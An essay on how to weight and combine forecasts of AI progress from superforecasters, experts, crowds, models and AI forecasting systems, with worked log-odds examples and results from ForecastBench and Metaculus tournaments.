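The staff disagreed widely about how to weight the five sources, but each person's weights give a probability between 54% and 59% that the technology arrives by 2050. The staff also weighted five mathematical models, whose median dates ran from 2052 to after 3000. For the models, the probability for 2050 ranges from 16% to 41% depending on whose weights are used. Weights matter most when the sources' forecasts are far apart, and these sources forecast dates too distant for anyone to check.

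Samotsvety combines its members' forecasts by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds, which is equivalent to averaging log odds (Samotsvety, 2022). Eleven members gave probabilities from 3% to 91.5% that AI with goals its makers didn't intend would take over by 2100, and the combined figure was 25%. Keeping the two extreme forecasts would have made it about 27%. The choice of members mattered more, as the combined figure was 14% among the five who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before they joined.

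Eli Lifland, who helped found Samotsvety, published his own ranking of forecasters alongside those forecasts. On AI risk, he most trusts people with good judgment who have spent a great deal of time on the subject, followed by Samotsvety and then superforecasters. He admits to bias in placing Samotsvety above superforecasters. He gives little weight to Metaculus because anyone can join, and because he guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done at least as much work as it takes to read one long report. A few months later, Epoch AI's staff gave Metaculus their second-largest weight, though they were rating forecasts of dates, not of risk. Nobody seems to have tested either set of judgments against outcomes.

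Metaculus gives extra weight to recent forecasts, and a test on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the site supports this. Weighting the median by recency lowered its Brier score from 0.134 to 0.121. Switching from the weighted median to a weighted geometric mean of odds lowered the score further, to 0.116, so discounting old forecasts helped more than changing the averaging formula. Those questions covered all subjects. On AI questions alone, the best evidence is Metaculus's own 2023 analysis, in which weighting people by past accuracy had mixed results.

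### One model, three dates

A forecast can shift by decades depending on whose judgment it relies on. In May 2023, researchers at Epoch AI released the Direct Approach model, which uses trends such as training spending and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reran the model using forecasts from the 2022 tournament as inputs.

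| Source of inputs | Yearly improvement in algorithms | Model's median date | Model's probability by 2070 | Group's own probability by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 2036 | 76% | – |
| Tournament experts | 1.4 to 1.7 times | 2052 | 65% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 2065 | 53% | 3.75% |

Growth in spending contributed most to the gap between the dates, followed by the improvement in algorithms. Both can be checked long before 2036. 80,000 Hours notes that the superforecasters' predictions about training compute have already proved wrong. That is a reason to distrust the 2065 date in particular. It also suggests combining the sources by taking each input from whoever has forecast it best, instead of averaging the final dates.

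The last column adds a further complication. Superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070 when the tournament's organizers asked them directly, but the model calculated 53% from their own inputs. For the direct question, AI counted as transformative only if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year, which many of them may have thought unlikely even with very capable AI. Anyone who gives superforecasters a weight of 0.3 still has to decide whether to apply it to their inputs or to their direct forecasts.

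Forecasts can differ as much because they define the event differently as because the forecasters disagree. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which the same researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Averaging forecasts for these two events would not estimate the date of either one.

### An example in log odds

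Suppose the question is whether an AI model will reach a certain benchmark score by the end of the year. Superforecasters give it 20%, experts 35% and an open crowd 45%. In log odds, these are −1.39, −0.62 and −0.20. With weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3:

0.3 × (−1.39) + 0.4 × (−0.62) + 0.3 × (−0.20) = −0.72

Converting back to a probability gives 1 / (1 + e^0.72) = 33%. Suppose someone then reads a week of excited posts about a new model, treats them as a forecast of 80%, and adds them as a fourth source. The other three weights shrink in proportion so that all four still add up to 1.

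| Superforecasters (20%) | Experts (35%) | Open crowd (45%) | Posts (80%) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 32% |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 27% |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 37% |
| 0.285 | 0.38 | 0.285 | 0.05 | 35% |
| 0.225 | 0.30 | 0.225 | 0.25 | 45% |

Doubling the weight on superforecasters or on the crowd moves the combined estimate by four to six points. Giving the posts a quarter of the weight moves it by twelve points, because they are so far from the other sources.

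A weight of 0.25 on the posts assumes about a one in four chance that they are right. Suppose that either the posts are right and the true probability is 80%, or the other sources are right and it is 33%. The best forecast is then 45%. A forecast of 35% would assume only about a one in twenty chance that the posts are right.

The evidence doesn't support a weight of 0.25. In the one scored test of forum posts that included AI questions, Reddit posts made slightly more answers about technology and AI wrong than they corrected. The analyst also made up the 80% figure. A weight of 0.05 does little harm. If 33% was the right forecast, moving to 35% raises the expected Brier score by about 0.0006, compared with 0.016 for moving to 45%. But a two-point change is hardly worth the work of measuring a week of posts. It is better to spend that time using the posts as leads, because a confirmed fact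 may justify a much larger change.

### Starting from the trend

The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat simple extrapolation. Extrapolation is therefore a sensible starting point, provided that there is a trend to extrapolate and the analyst can decide which one to use. Todd's early forecasts often fell between two trends, and he says he also gave too little weight to further acceleration. He thinks he had stopped compromising between trends by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterward.

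Forecasts based on rival trends are better combined by averaging their probabilities than their log odds. Suppose an event has a 2% chance if progress returns to the slower trend and a 60% chance if the faster one continues, and each trend is equally likely. The probability of the event is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 60% = 31%. Averaging the log odds would give 15%, which is too low because only one of the trends can continue. Averaging log odds suits forecasts from people who have each already weighed both possibilities. In its review, Epoch AI likewise averaged probabilities across models and log odds across people.

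The analyst next looks for reasons to depart from the trend. If the experts' 35% comes from the same graph that the analyst has just extrapolated, giving the graph and the experts separate weights counts the graph twice. The experts' written explanations can help the analyst tell whether this is the case. An expert who mentions that errors in a benchmark will keep scores below 90% has added information, while one who says that scores have been rising quickly is repeating what the graph already shows.

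A plausible reason can still be wrong, as was the one many respondents to the 2025 open survey gave for expecting low scores on Cybench. It is safer to check how often similar reasons have mattered before, and to adjust the forecast only part of the way toward what the reason suggests.

### Correcting for past errors

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, but raising their next forecasts by the size of their last misses requires care. In the open survey, the medians for the four benchmarks scored in percentages were too low by an average of 6.6 points. Cybench accounts for most of that, and without it the average is about 2 points. The average error was 5.0 points until the OSWorld result changed from 66.3% to 72.6%, after Epoch AI had published its analysis. The survey's median for SWE-bench Verified was too high, so adding 6.6 points would have made that forecast worse.

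A partial correction is safer. Suppose superforecasters' past AI forecasts would have been most accurate with 1 added to their log odds. Applied in full, this turns their 20% into 40%. But suppose their record contains only as much information as four independent questions, and the analyst treats the starting assumption of no bias as worth twelve. Then:

correction used = 4 / (4 + 12) × 1 = 0.25

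Their forecast rises from 20% to 24%, rather than to the 40% that the full correction would give, and the combined forecast in the example rises from 33% to 34%. Choosing twelve is a judgment, but it makes the analyst account for how short the record is. Even four may be too high, given how closely related the benchmark questions in the 2022 tournament were.

Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. By spring 2026, the superforecasters on the expert panel expected eight-hour software tasks sooner than the experts did, which suggests they had already adjusted. An analyst who corrects a 2026 forecast for their 2022 error may be correcting a bias they no longer have. It is better to measure bias only from forecasts made since the group last visibly changed its views, though this leaves even fewer questions to measure it with.

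The correction should also apply only to questions like the ones that revealed the bias. In the open survey, people who underestimated AI companies' revenue overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. Shifting every forecast toward AI having a larger effect would have improved the revenue forecasts but made the forecasts of public worry less accurate.

### Weights for different questions and horizons

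Politics increasingly affects the course of AI, and forecasters with good records on the technology may be poor guides to the politics. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, and his estimate of the size of the largest training run in 2024 was close. But he overestimated the surge in AI propaganda and wrongly expected the internet to split into separate ideological camps.

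This is a reason to give superforecasters, whose records come mostly from politics, more weight on questions such as whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI. A weight of 0.6, as in the third row of the table above, would be a reasonable experiment. The evidence for it is still weak, because Nardo compares lists of hits and misses from a few scenarios, without probabilities or scores, and nobody has shown that superforecasters do better on the politics of AI.

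The case for unequal weights is weaker for long-term questions. Sempere (2023) argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for such questions. Sempere is a founder of Samotsvety, which warns that its own record comes mostly from questions that resolved within twelve months (Samotsvety, 2023).

Two groups with excellent short-term records can also disagree about the long term. Superforecasters in 2022 gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048, while Samotsvety in January 2023 gave it about 30% by 2030. The comparison is indirect because ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts. But Samotsvety's forecast also rose in four months, from 32% by late 2042 to roughly 50% by 2041, partly because its members had spent time using the latest systems. The two figures are based on somewhat different definitions of AGI.

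For a question that resolves in three months, each source's weight should depend on its past accuracy on similar questions and the date of its forecast. No source has a record of forecasting twenty years ahead, so there is little basis for weighting them very unequally on a question that far out. Equal weights don't make the combined forecast reliable, and the spread between the sources shows the uncertainty better than their average does.

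### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters, and they can answer a question in minutes. Hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of each overall score comes from "dataset" questions about figures such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from "market" questions taken from forecasting sites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that a system from Cassi AI was statistically tied with superforecasters overall. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large in the superforecasters' favor would arise by chance about 41% of the time. The gaps between superforecasters and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also small enough to be due to chance. Cassi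 AI's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, had objected to the comparison that spring. Its main complaint, in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, is that superforecasters answered one set of questions in mid-2024 and AI systems are answering others now. The benchmark adjusts for difficulty, but it doesn't compare the two groups on the same questions. The superforecasters also worked under time pressure, without teams or a chance to update their forecasts, while AI developers now know what kinds of dataset question to expect.

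Another of its arguments is already out of date. In April, superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.039 on market questions and the best AI system had 0.059. Good Judgment called this a commanding lead, but it was gone three months later. The objection about different questions has grown stronger, since the human forecasts get older every month. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that objection and planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

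A tournament on Metaculus avoids several of these problems. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* compares ten professional forecasters with a team of ten bots on the same 99 questions from early 2026. The site chose the bots by their results on other questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts. On each question, the bots' score was:

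100 × ln(bots' probability for the outcome / professionals' probability for the outcome)

The bots averaged −1.25, meaning they typically gave the actual outcome about 1% less probability than the professionals did. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the teams could have been equally good. In the second quarter of 2025, the score had been −20, or about 18% less probability. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

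Bots have also entered the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to everyone. By 20 August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in the summer round, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with one of the companies involved, likens such results to exhibition matches. A high rank can also mislead. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple bot came 33rd out of 1,130 people in the spring round, in the top 3%, but it was also 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

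### Whether AI forecasters add anything new

An AI system that has read the crowd's forecast may simply repeat it. When ForecastBench prompts included market prices, GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and 26 of its 122 answers matched them exactly. If an AI system in the example copies the crowd's 45% and the analyst gives it a weight of 0.25, the crowd's effective weight rises from 0.30 to 0.475, and the combined forecast rises from 33% to 36% without any new evidence.

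Several AI systems may also provide little more information than one. In a survey after the Metaculus tournament, the ten best-placed outside developers who replied all said they used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts. If ten bots' errors have a correlation of 0.8, together they provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters. Consistent with this, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, teams of two to ten scored about −2, and larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined.

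On the other hand, AI systems can read sources that human forecasters skip. De Neufville reports that, for a question about Ethiopia, one company's system read election results in Amharic from the electoral board's documents. Averaging an AI system's forecasts with a human crowd's has also produced better Brier scores than either alone, which couldn't happen if the system only copied the crowd. An analyst can check whether a forecast is borrowed by running the same system twice, once with access to posts and market prices and once without. If the second forecast is much closer to even odds and includes no independent reasoning, the first was mostly borrowed from those posts and prices.

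None of these results shows how well AI systems forecast AI progress. ForecastBench's dataset questions come from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. AI was one of 17 subjects in the Metaculus tournament, and the published results don't include a separate score for it. Some of the tournament's questions about AI companies were really about law or finance, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public.

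The limited evidence on forecasts of AI progress is discouraging. Alexander writes that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September. If that solution counts, the forecast's Brier score is 0.90. Some experts doubt that AI is a special case, and one question can't settle whether it is.

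The bots may even favor the status quo, a habit that hurt superforecasters in 2022. The standard prompt that Metaculus gives its own bots includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This advice is sound for most of the tournament's questions but poor for a benchmark whose scores double in a year. Developers could test a different prompt on resolved AI questions if the model's training data predates the outcomes.

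Without such a test, an AI system is best treated as one more superforecaster and included in that group's weight. If its forecast in the example is 25% and the superforecasters' is 20%, averaging the two in log odds gives 22%, which raises the combined forecast by about one percentage point.
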